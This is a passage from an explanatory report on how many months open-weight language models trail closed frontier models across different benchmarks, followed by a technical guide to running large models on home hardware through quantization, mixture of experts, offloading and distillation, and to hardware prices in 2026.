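The rise from 3.5 months to four by May 2026 isn't good evidence that the lag is growing either. The October study averaged over score levels, while the May study averaged over days and so included the time each leading open-weight model spent aging until another replaced it. Four months is also well within the range of the earlier estimate.

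### The same models on two indices

The choice of index matters even more. The table gives the lag at release for six well-known open-weight models. The Artificial Analysis figures come from yaroslavvb for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and from Raschka for the others. The ECI figures are calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, under the strict rule that a closed model must have scored at least as high as the open one.

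| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2.3 months | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 months | 4.4 months |

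The Intelligence Index and the ECI show opposite trends in how far DeepSeek trails closed models. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lag shrank from almost ten months to about two on the Intelligence Index, but grew from three and a half months to more than eight on the ECI.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines about ten tests that are hard for current models, and its makers run the same version on old models. yaroslavvb warns that 2023 models all score near the bottom, where their order is mostly noise. The ECI jointly estimates test difficulty and model ability, which makes it easier to compare models that took different tests. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a June 2026 forum post, prefers the ECI for this reason. It reports that the lag on the Intelligence Index shrank strangely fast at the end, and that the ECI gave a noticeably different curve.

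The Intelligence Index may also overstate how well recent open-weight models perform. Lambert argues that Chinese developers can keep up on any test for which someone can build a similar training environment, and that the tests in this index are of that kind. Outside evidence on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is closer to the ECI figure. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks, or five to eight months behind closed models.

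One weakness of the ECI is that its scores change as new results come in. In May 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark had a score of 155.1, which put it two months behind the frontier at release. By September its score had fallen to 152.6, although neither Muse Spark nor its rivals had changed, and this increased the lag at release to more than four and a half months.

The lag can also depend on a single closed model. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and the first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, 133 days before Moonshot announced K3. Without OpenAI's Pro models, the first would be GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the lag would be 84 days, seven weeks shorter. Whether to count an unusually expensive version of a model is a matter of judgement.

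### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the questions in a public test or on very similar tasks. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public tests will make the lag look shorter than it is. Such training is harder with a private test, whose makers keep the questions secret.

A 2026 study of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. For most of the benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every 5% of the score and counted the months between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so, which gave about 110 measurements. On both groups of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

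Measuring by thresholds tends to give longer lags than looking back from a model's top score, because a new open-weight model may cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. One crossing by Kimi K2.5, for example, counted as a ten-month lag. But the researchers used the same method for both groups of tests, so this doesn't explain why the lag on private tests was nearly twice as long.

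The private figure has other flaws. Private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised the closed models' scores. These problems make 8 to 10 months an upper estimate for what the tests measure. The difference between the groups is still too big to dismiss, and Epoch AI warns that its figures may be too low because open-weight models do worse on private tests.

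The tests that developers choose for their announcements are even less reliable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But on the ECI, K3 was about level with Opus 4.8 and almost four points behind Sol.

The lag also varies with the task. Mozilla reports that K3 debuted in first place in a contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it, so the open-weight lag there was zero. On a test of professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider on a test of finding several scattered facts in a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41%.

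Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills.

Everyday use is harder to score. Lambert finds that open-weight models handle long inputs less well and that he has to restart them more often, but he also says they do surprisingly well on many obscure tests. Cloutier and colleagues ranked K3 above Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks but still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it. Lambert says there is very little evidence either way for newer uses in law, accounting and medicine, and he expects open-weight models to be weakest there.

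### Unreleased models and unmatched levels

All these lags are counted from a closed model's public release, but the developer has the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Counted from the end of training, Llama 3.1 405B took about 23 months to match it. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, the company had it for 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

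The right starting date depends on the purpose. Counting from the closed model's public release measures how long a capability was available only through a company's servers, while counting from the end of training measures how long the developer had to study the risks. Open developers also need time between training and release, so the gap in research progress between open and closed developers is smaller than the second count suggests.

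Averaging only completed waits also biases the result, because it leaves out levels that no open-weight model has reached yet. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 158.6 after 180 days, which was already longer than K3's whole lag at its announcement. The October 2025 average of 3.5 months has this bias. The study of 17 benchmarks partly avoids it by assigning each lag to the date the open-weight model caught up, which makes the latest figures comparable with earlier ones but does not provide a forecast.

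### Is the lag shrinking?

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) measured how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones on all 18 Artificial Analysis metrics available to the author. The average lag was almost perfectly flat, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. The date in the title comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who founded a company that serves open-weight models, didn't take that prediction very seriously because of the results across all 18 metrics.

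The lag was not zero on that date. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind closed models on the related Progress Index.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that open developers are speeding up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each:

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight match | Wait |
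|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The wait roughly halves each time. The researchers tested carefully, running most of the benchmarks themselves and serving the open-weight models with the software and settings in use when those models came out. But the trend has only three points, so it depends heavily on which models are chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the researchers' own tests, and an open-weight model took six months to match it. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in seven and a half months, less than half the time in the table.

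The second row is also open to dispute. Raschka's index shows the original R1 matching o1-preview in January 2025, a lag of little more than four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems, concludes, as Cloutier and colleagues do, that the original R1 had not fully caught up.

Mozilla's estimate comes from a different kind of measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trend lines to these horizons and found that the closed one was 1.74 times as long as the open one. The closed horizon doubled every 5.5 months and the open one every 3.9. A factor of 1.74 is log₂(1.74) = 0.8 doublings, so closed models were at the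 present open level

0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months

ago. This is the lag that Mozilla reports. Looking forward instead, open-weight models would need 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months to reach the present closed level. The two answers differ because the open line is rising faster. If both trends continued, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with every doubling of the task length. Mozilla calls its fit a simplified one, and small errors in the doubling times would change this forecast a great deal.

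| Measure | Recent lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at release | 3.4 months (June 2026) | Shrinking since mid-2024 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, best open-weight model at release | 2.1 months (November 2026) | No clear trend |
| Average of 18 Artificial Analysis metrics | Just under 5 months | Steady |
| ECI, strict rule, at release | 4.4 months (July 2026) | Rose in early 2025, no clear trend since |
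| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | Growing since January 2025 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | Growing since January 2025 |
| METR time horizons, Mozilla's fit | 4.4 months | Shrinking |
| First closed model of each era | 4.8–6 months | Shrinking |

The ECI entry uses the same September 2026 scores as the earlier comparison. By the strict rule, DeepSeek-R1 was about one month behind closed models in January 2025. Each model that has since taken the lead among open-weight models was three to eight months behind at release.

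The lag is shrinking mostly on tests of coding and the tasks that developers are currently competing on. On broader or less familiar tests, it tends to look steady or growing. One would expect this pattern if open developers concentrate their smaller budgets on the most visible skills. The progress in coding still matters, since many customers pay for it.

The evidence for growth predates the latest releases, though. The study of 17 benchmarks came before Kimi K3. According to Mozilla, K3 cut the gap on the ECI from an average of eight points earlier in the year to five by 1 September. K3.1 Pro followed in November with the shortest lag of any release Raschka lists. Two releases from one company are too few to establish a new trend, and without more results on private tests it is unclear how much of the improvement is general.

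### Chinese and American open-weight models

The lag for Chinese models has a different history from the lag for open-weight models, though people often treat the two groups as the same. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average is twice the October 2025 estimate for open-weight models over nearly the same period. Much of the difference comes from the early years, when Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models. In the study of 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open-weight models barely changed the results from July 2024 onwards but clearly lengthened the lag before then.

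Since then, Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones. At the end of April 2026, the highest-scoring American open-weight model in Epoch AI's data was Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 142.4 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking had passed that level eight months before Gemma's release. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Gemma has about an eighth as many weights as the Qwen model.

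Amazon narrowed the difference on 1 December 2026 by publishing the weights of Ergo, a much larger model. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two days later, Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier and K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. If no Chinese developer had published weights in 2026, the open-weight lag on that index would have been about six months in early December instead of three.

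## How a large model is made to run on a home computer

The open-weight models that come closest to the best closed models are mostly too large for a home computer. Whether a machine can run a model at a bearable speed depends mainly on how much memory the machine has and how fast it can read that memory. Engineers can store the weights less precisely, use only some of them for each token, move part of the model into slower memory or train a smaller model. Each of these methods lowers quality, reduces speed or requires more money.

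### The memory rule

The memory a model needs is

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8 + cache

A running model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token of the prompt and the answer so far, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In the smallest LLaMA, each token adds two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or half a megabyte per token. The cache for the longest text this model accepts, 2,048 tokens, therefore takes about 1 gigabyte. Newer designs need less cache per token but accept far longer texts.

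The weights alone come to:

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Fits a 32 GB graphics card? | Fits a 128 GB laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | At 4 bits | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | No | No |

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*. At 4 bits per weight, it runs on a server with eight professional graphics cards or on a DGX Station, an Nvidia workstation that fits under a desk, according to *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026). Fitting it on a 128 GB laptop would allow only 1.36 bits per weight (128 × 8 / 753), with no memory left for the cache or the operating system. Kimi K3 is even harder to run at home. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* cuts most of the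 model to 2.5 bits per weight and still needs a server with eight H200 data-centre chips.

### How quantization works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse scale. The simplest method has four steps:

1. Split the weights into groups, often of 32 to 256.
2. In each group, take the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the largest whole number the format can hold, which is 7 at 4 bits if one bit gives the sign. The result is the group's scale.
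3. Divide every weight by the scale, round to the nearest whole number and store that number.
4. When the model runs, multiply each stored number by the scale to get an approximate weight.

For example, a group might contain the four weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. The scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −3.2, 1.4 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these integers by the scale gives the weights the model runs with, which are 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, here 0.05.

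At 8 bits the whole numbers go up to 127, so the steps are much finer. At 2 bits this scheme has only −1, 0 and 1:

| Original weight | After 8 bits | After 4 bits | After 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −0.320 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 0.138 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |

One unusually large weight reduces the precision of the others in its group. If the first weight were 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would round to zero. Smaller groups limit this error to fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is why 4-bit files are larger than the size calculated from the memory rule.

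Better methods round more carefully. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. AWQ protects the weights that matter most on a sample of text. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) compared both with simple rounding on two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. GPTQ reduced accuracy the least, while simple rounding to 4 bits reduced it substantially for the 32-billion-weight Qwen3. A developer can also train a model for 4-bit storage, as Google did for versions of Gemma 4 and Moonshot did for Kimi K3.

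Precision can also vary within a model. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights and would take 142 GB at 4 bits per weight, too much for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes an 80.8 GB version, made by a programmer known as antirez, that stores most of the weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive parts at 8 bits.

### What the rounding costs

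The loss in quality is close to nothing at 8 bits per weight and small on ordinary benchmarks at 4 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the 4-bit loss at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* calls the company's own 4-bit and 5-bit versions of GLM-5.2 "generally lossless". Unsloth also measured how often a compressed version and the original rank the same next token first. The 2-bit version agreed with the original about 82% of the time and the 1-bit version 76.2%. (The bit counts in these names are approximate. The 1-bit file is 86% smaller than the 16-bit one, so it averages 2.2 bits per weight.) Many disagreements are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but a long task involves thousands of tokens, and each is a chance for a harmful disagreement.

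Long tasks with tools are therefore a harder test. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran six open-weight models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each agent talked to a simulated customer and called software tools to solve the problem, in 456 conversations per setting. No model's success rate fell significantly at 4 bits. But the logs for the telephone-support tasks show what the success rate hid:

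| Model | Success, 16 bits | Success, 4 bits | Calls to tools the agent didn't have, 16 bits | Same, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Gemma's success rate held up because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered before reaching that limit. When Jang and colleagues counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. A real system that locks an account after a few errors would behave more like this stricter test.

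Gemma already made almost all of the mistakes at 16 bits. Jang and colleagues think rounding changes the outcome only where two options were nearly tied, so it should do little harm to a model that seldom has near-ties, such as Qwen-3.6. At 8 bits, the telephone-support agents made no more invalid calls than before rounding.

In other tests, too, the damage depended on the task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit storage lowered performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that programming agents can keep the same final score at 4 bits but use tools differently and fail in different ways.

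Small differences between 8-bit and 4-bit models deserve little trust, though. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested how well two small models recovered when a tool temporarily failed. With one prompt, the 8-bit Llama scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit version. When Hu rescored the same logs with a stricter rule on output format, the 4-bit version scored 15 points higher.

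Below 3 bits the damage is clear, at least in small models. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) gave three models of 7 to 11 billion weights 67 tasks that involved using tools to look up and convert weather data, with instructions in Polish. Between 3 and 2 bits, the share of tasks solved fell from 72% to 4% for the best model, 46% to 15% for the second and 22% to 1% for the third. At 2 bits, the best model mostly made up an answer instead of using the tools.

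In an early run, the collapse appeared between 4 and 3 bits, but Prejzner traced that to a scoring fault that marked models down for rounding numbers they had computed correctly. GLM-5.2 seems to hold up much better at 2 bits. This may be because it has about seventy times as many weights, but it was also tested on next-token agreement, which is easier than finishing a task.

### The speed rule and mixture of experts

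To write one token, a computer has to read every weight that the token uses, and it reads them again for the next token. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from memory each second. Quantization therefore makes a model faster as well as smaller.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the bytes read in another way. Most of its layers contain many small networks side by side, called experts. For each token x, a small trained network called the router scores the experts, and the software runs only the few with the highest scores:

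output = Σ g_i × E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, g_i is its weight in the mix, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. According to the cloud company Vultr, each token in GLM-5.2 uses eight of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. About 40 billion of the model's 753 billion weights are active at a time. Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its experts, 16 of 896, plus two shared ones, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

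All the experts still have to stay in memory, so the design saves reading and arithmetic but no space.

In *I tried to organize the state of local LLMs*, Mori Shige (2026) measured one model of each kind on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 273 gigabytes per second. The ceilings below assume exactly 4 bits per weight and ignore the cache.

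| | Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 27 billion | 3 billion |
| Bytes read per token | 13.5 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Ceiling | 273 / 13.5 = 20 tokens per second | 273 / 1.5 = 182 tokens per second |
| Measured | 12.1 tokens per second | 76.7 tokens per second |

The mixture-of-experts model is larger but ran six times as fast. Neither model reached its ceiling, because 4-bit files keep some weights at higher precision and the computer also has to read the cache and coordinate the work. A reasonable guess is that a dense model will run at half its ceiling. *The LLM Time Machine* (jhammant, 2026) reports about 8 tokens per second, against a ceiling of 15, for a dense 41-gigabyte model on a laptop with a bandwidth of 614 gigabytes per second.

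Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one reading of the weights, instead of just one, without changing the quality of the text. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. With speculative decoding on, Mori Shige's dense model went from 12.1 to 29.4 tokens per second, above the ceiling of 20 for generating one token at a time, and the mixture-of-experts model went from 76.7 to 108.3.

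### Keeping part of the model in ordinary memory

In an ordinary desktop computer, the graphics card has a small amount of very fast memory, and the main processor has a larger amount of slower, cheaper memory (RAM). Offloading splits a model between the two. With a mixture-of-experts model, the software keeps the parts that every token uses on the card and most of the experts in RAM, so for each token it has to read only the chosen experts from RAM. A dense model gains much less from offloading because each token needs every weight stored in RAM.

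Unsloth's *glm 5.1* gives an example with GLM-5.2's predecessor, which is about the same size. The predecessor's 2-bit version takes up 236 GB and runs on a computer with a 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of RAM. If the RAM is too small, the program can read weights from the disk, which is slower still.

Offloading can be slow for the largest models. On the discussion pages of Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, one user reported that the 3-bit version of the model generated 4.2 tokens per second on a workstation with a 32 GB RTX 5090 and 384 GB of RAM, so an answer of 3,225 tokens took almost 13 minutes. Speculative decoding slowed it to 1.4 tokens per second. Another user, with two 96 GB professional cards and 512 GB of RAM, complained of getting only about 3 tokens per second from the 4-bit version, so better settings might have helped.

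Apple's recent machines and some small PCs avoid the split because they have unified memory, one large pool that the processor and the graphics chip share. Unsloth ran the 1-bit GLM-5.2 on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of unified memory at about 21.6 tokens per second. This was five times the speed of the RTX 5090 workstation, though at lower precision.

### Training a smaller model

When a model can't shrink any further and still work, the remaining option is to distil it into a student model with fewer weights. The student can start as a cut-down copy of its teacher. One model that Prejzner tested was made this way. Its developers removed parts of an 11-billion-weight Polish model to leave 7 billion weights, then trained the smaller model to match the original's next-token probabilities.

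Some abilities are lost in this process. At 3 bits, the parent model solved 72% of Prejzner's tasks and the child model solved 46%. In one kind of task, the model was told to use the first city in a list that was not in order of distance. At 8 bits, the parent passed all six tasks of this kind and the child passed none, although six tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

A model with fewer weights is also faster, since the computer reads less for each token. jhammant estimates that Qwen 3.6 27B would write about 22 tokens per second on the laptop that ran Qwen 2.5 72B at about 8. Better data and longer training, as well as distillation, have improved small models.

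### Machines and prices in late 2026

People buying a computer for home use mostly choose between a fast graphics card with little memory and a slower machine with a lot of memory. The last column shows the result of the speed rule for a dense 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits.

| Machine | Memory for the model | Bandwidth per second | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 graphics card (2020) | 24 GB | about 930 GB | 69 |
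| RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB | 130 |
| Small PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | about 256 GB | 19 |
| MacBook Pro with M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB | 45 |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 256 GB | 819 GB | 61 |

Machines with large memories suit mixture-of-experts models best. A dense model with 70 billion weights fits in the DGX Spark's memory, but it ran at only a few tokens per second when Mori Shige tried it.

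All this hardware became much more expensive in 2026. The RTX 5090 had a list price of $1,999, but by early September it cost $5,090 in the United States, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). In mid-November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* put the cheapest air-cooled cards at at least three times the list price, or about $6,000. The RTX 5080, the next model down, has half the memory and a list price of $999. It reached $2,000 in October, according to Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price in ten countries, found that prices rose 35% in three months.

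Small PCs with 128 GB of unified memory also became more expensive. Mori Shige found some for around $1,500 at the start of the year, but by July the realistic minimum was $1,800 to $2,000, and some sellers were asking more than $3,000. Apple stopped selling the Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, which could have held GLM-5.2 at 4 bits.

The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres buy in enormous quantities. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will rise from 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics are struggling to absorb the higher costs. The problem is worse for the RTX 5090 because Nvidia's supply of the card is limited.

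Memory looks likely to stay expensive for some time. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM, the main type of memory, for two to three quarters. Compounding the quarterly forecasts for 2027 in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives an average price at the end of 2027 that is 8% to 31% higher than a year earlier.

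People who already own a suitable computer can still run each new model that fits it. Everyone else has to buy the hardware, and the price of the fastest cards roughly tripled while the models that fit them were improving.

### Long inputs, slow reading and many agents

Long texts use more memory and slow the model down, because the computer has to store the cache and read it for every new token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that on recent MacBook Pros, generation slows by 30% to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models become barely usable beyond 64,000. GLM-5.2 accepts about a million tokens, but the user with the RTX 5090 limited it to 16,384. Unsloth's *GLM 5.2 GGUF* describes a design change that cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at the full million, though the cache still has to fit in memory.

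A computer also has to read the prompt before it can answer. It can process many prompt tokens each time it reads the weights, so the limit is usually arithmetic, which data-centre chips do far faster than home computers. Running GLM-5.2, the RTX 5090 workstation took 85 seconds to read a prompt of 1,312 tokens, or about 15 tokens per second. At that rate, a programming project of 100,000 tokens would take almost two hours. The machine with two professional cards read 77 tokens per second, so the same project would take 22 minutes. Software can keep the cache from one request to the next, which helps when an agent returns to the same files. In that user's log, the first prompt took 159 seconds to read, but for a follow-up request the computer had to read only 3,563 new tokens, which took 32 seconds.

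Running several agents at once is more efficient than running one, since reading the weights once can produce a token for each of them. But every agent needs its own cache, and memory soon runs out. Osman says that eight RTX 3090s, with 192 gigabytes of memory in total, can run roughly 15 agents on a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, but he gives neither their speed nor the length of their texts. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from running several agents, because agents working on different tasks use different experts and the computer has to read more of the model at each step. A data centre can spread that reading over hundreds of customers.

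## How long frontier performance takes to reach one consumer machine

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to fit on one gaming graphics card trailed frontier models by an average of six to twelve months, depending on the test.

The researchers first worked out how large a model each card could hold. They required all the weights to fit in the card's own memory at about 4 bits each, along with the cache for 8,000 tokens of text. For the 24 GB RTX 4090, the sum in binary gigabytes was

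13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2.0 (other software) = 22.2

out of 22.4 available, which allows about 27 billion weights. They set the limits at 28 billion weights for this card and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. Within those limits they picked the leading open-weight models from public rankings. They preferred independent test scores, since developers' own tend to be slightly higher. For each measure they then fitted one line through the best small models over time and another through the best models of any kind, and averaged the time between the two lines.

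| Measure | What it tests | Average local lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | People's votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

The lag was longest on LMArena, but small models were gaining 125 points a year, faster than the frontier's 80. The highest-scoring small model in the data, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B of July 2025, scored 1,382 points. OpenAI's o1, released 7.8 months earlier, scored higher.

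The limit of 8,000 tokens favors small models. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to 15 binary gigabytes. By the same calculation, the RTX 5090 would then hold about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion, although newer model designs need less cache. But people who accept slower answers can keep part of a larger model in ordinary memory, which would shorten the lag a little.

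### The best model for a 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. For each of five dates, the author picked the open-weight model with the highest Artificial Analysis score that fit in memory and generated at least five tokens per second.

| Date | Model | Score (version 4.0 of the index) |
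|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 entry breaks the author's rule, because Qwen 2.5 72B still fitted on the machine and scored higher. The series also omits QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released on 6 March 2025. In Epoch AI's data, which use an older version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 26. The improvement between March and October 2025 was therefore probably more gradual than it appears in the table.

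The score rose 4.7-fold in two years, which the author describes as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. But a ratio of index scores is not a ratio of ability, because the zero point and the difficulty of the tests are choices that the test makers made. The ratio also depends on the measure, as the scores of two small models in Epoch AI's data show:

| Measure | Mistral 7B (2023) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (July 2025) | Ratio |
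|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 2025 version | 1 | 53 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | 18% | 71% | 3.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25% | 81% | 3.2 |
| LMArena | 1,113 | 1,382 | 1.2 |

These scores don't show whether the newer model is 53 times as able or 1.2 times. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests when models get too good at them. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 of the index replaced its predecessor, though the models were the same. The laptop extrapolation gave a score of about 75 by May 2027, but the index has since moved to version 5, so nobody can check that forecast on the current scale.

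A lag is a safer measure than a ratio because it depends only on which model scored higher, and stretching the scale doesn't change that. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 48 on the same version of the index. DeepSeek V4 Flash came out in April 2026, so the laptop was at least five months behind. The gap may have been larger in practice, because the score comes from the full-precision model and the laptop runs a version with most weights cut to about 2 bits.

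### Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.2

On 14 August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one gaming graphics card when quantized to 4 bits. The venture capitalist Tunguz wrote that it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many weights.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* confirms Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 at its highest reasoning setting. But GLM-5.2's score of 51 dates from before 6 August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a new model for grading answers and republished every score. Most scores moved by less than a point. On 17 August, Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the small model "truly astonishing" but put it one point behind GLM-5.2, which implies that GLM-5.2 then had 53.

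Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.2 also have similar scores on individual tests. Qwen3.8-27B scored 90.5% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. GLM-5.2 scored 89% and 78% on the same tests, according to *GLM-5.2 is the leading open weights model on the Intelligence Index v4.1*.

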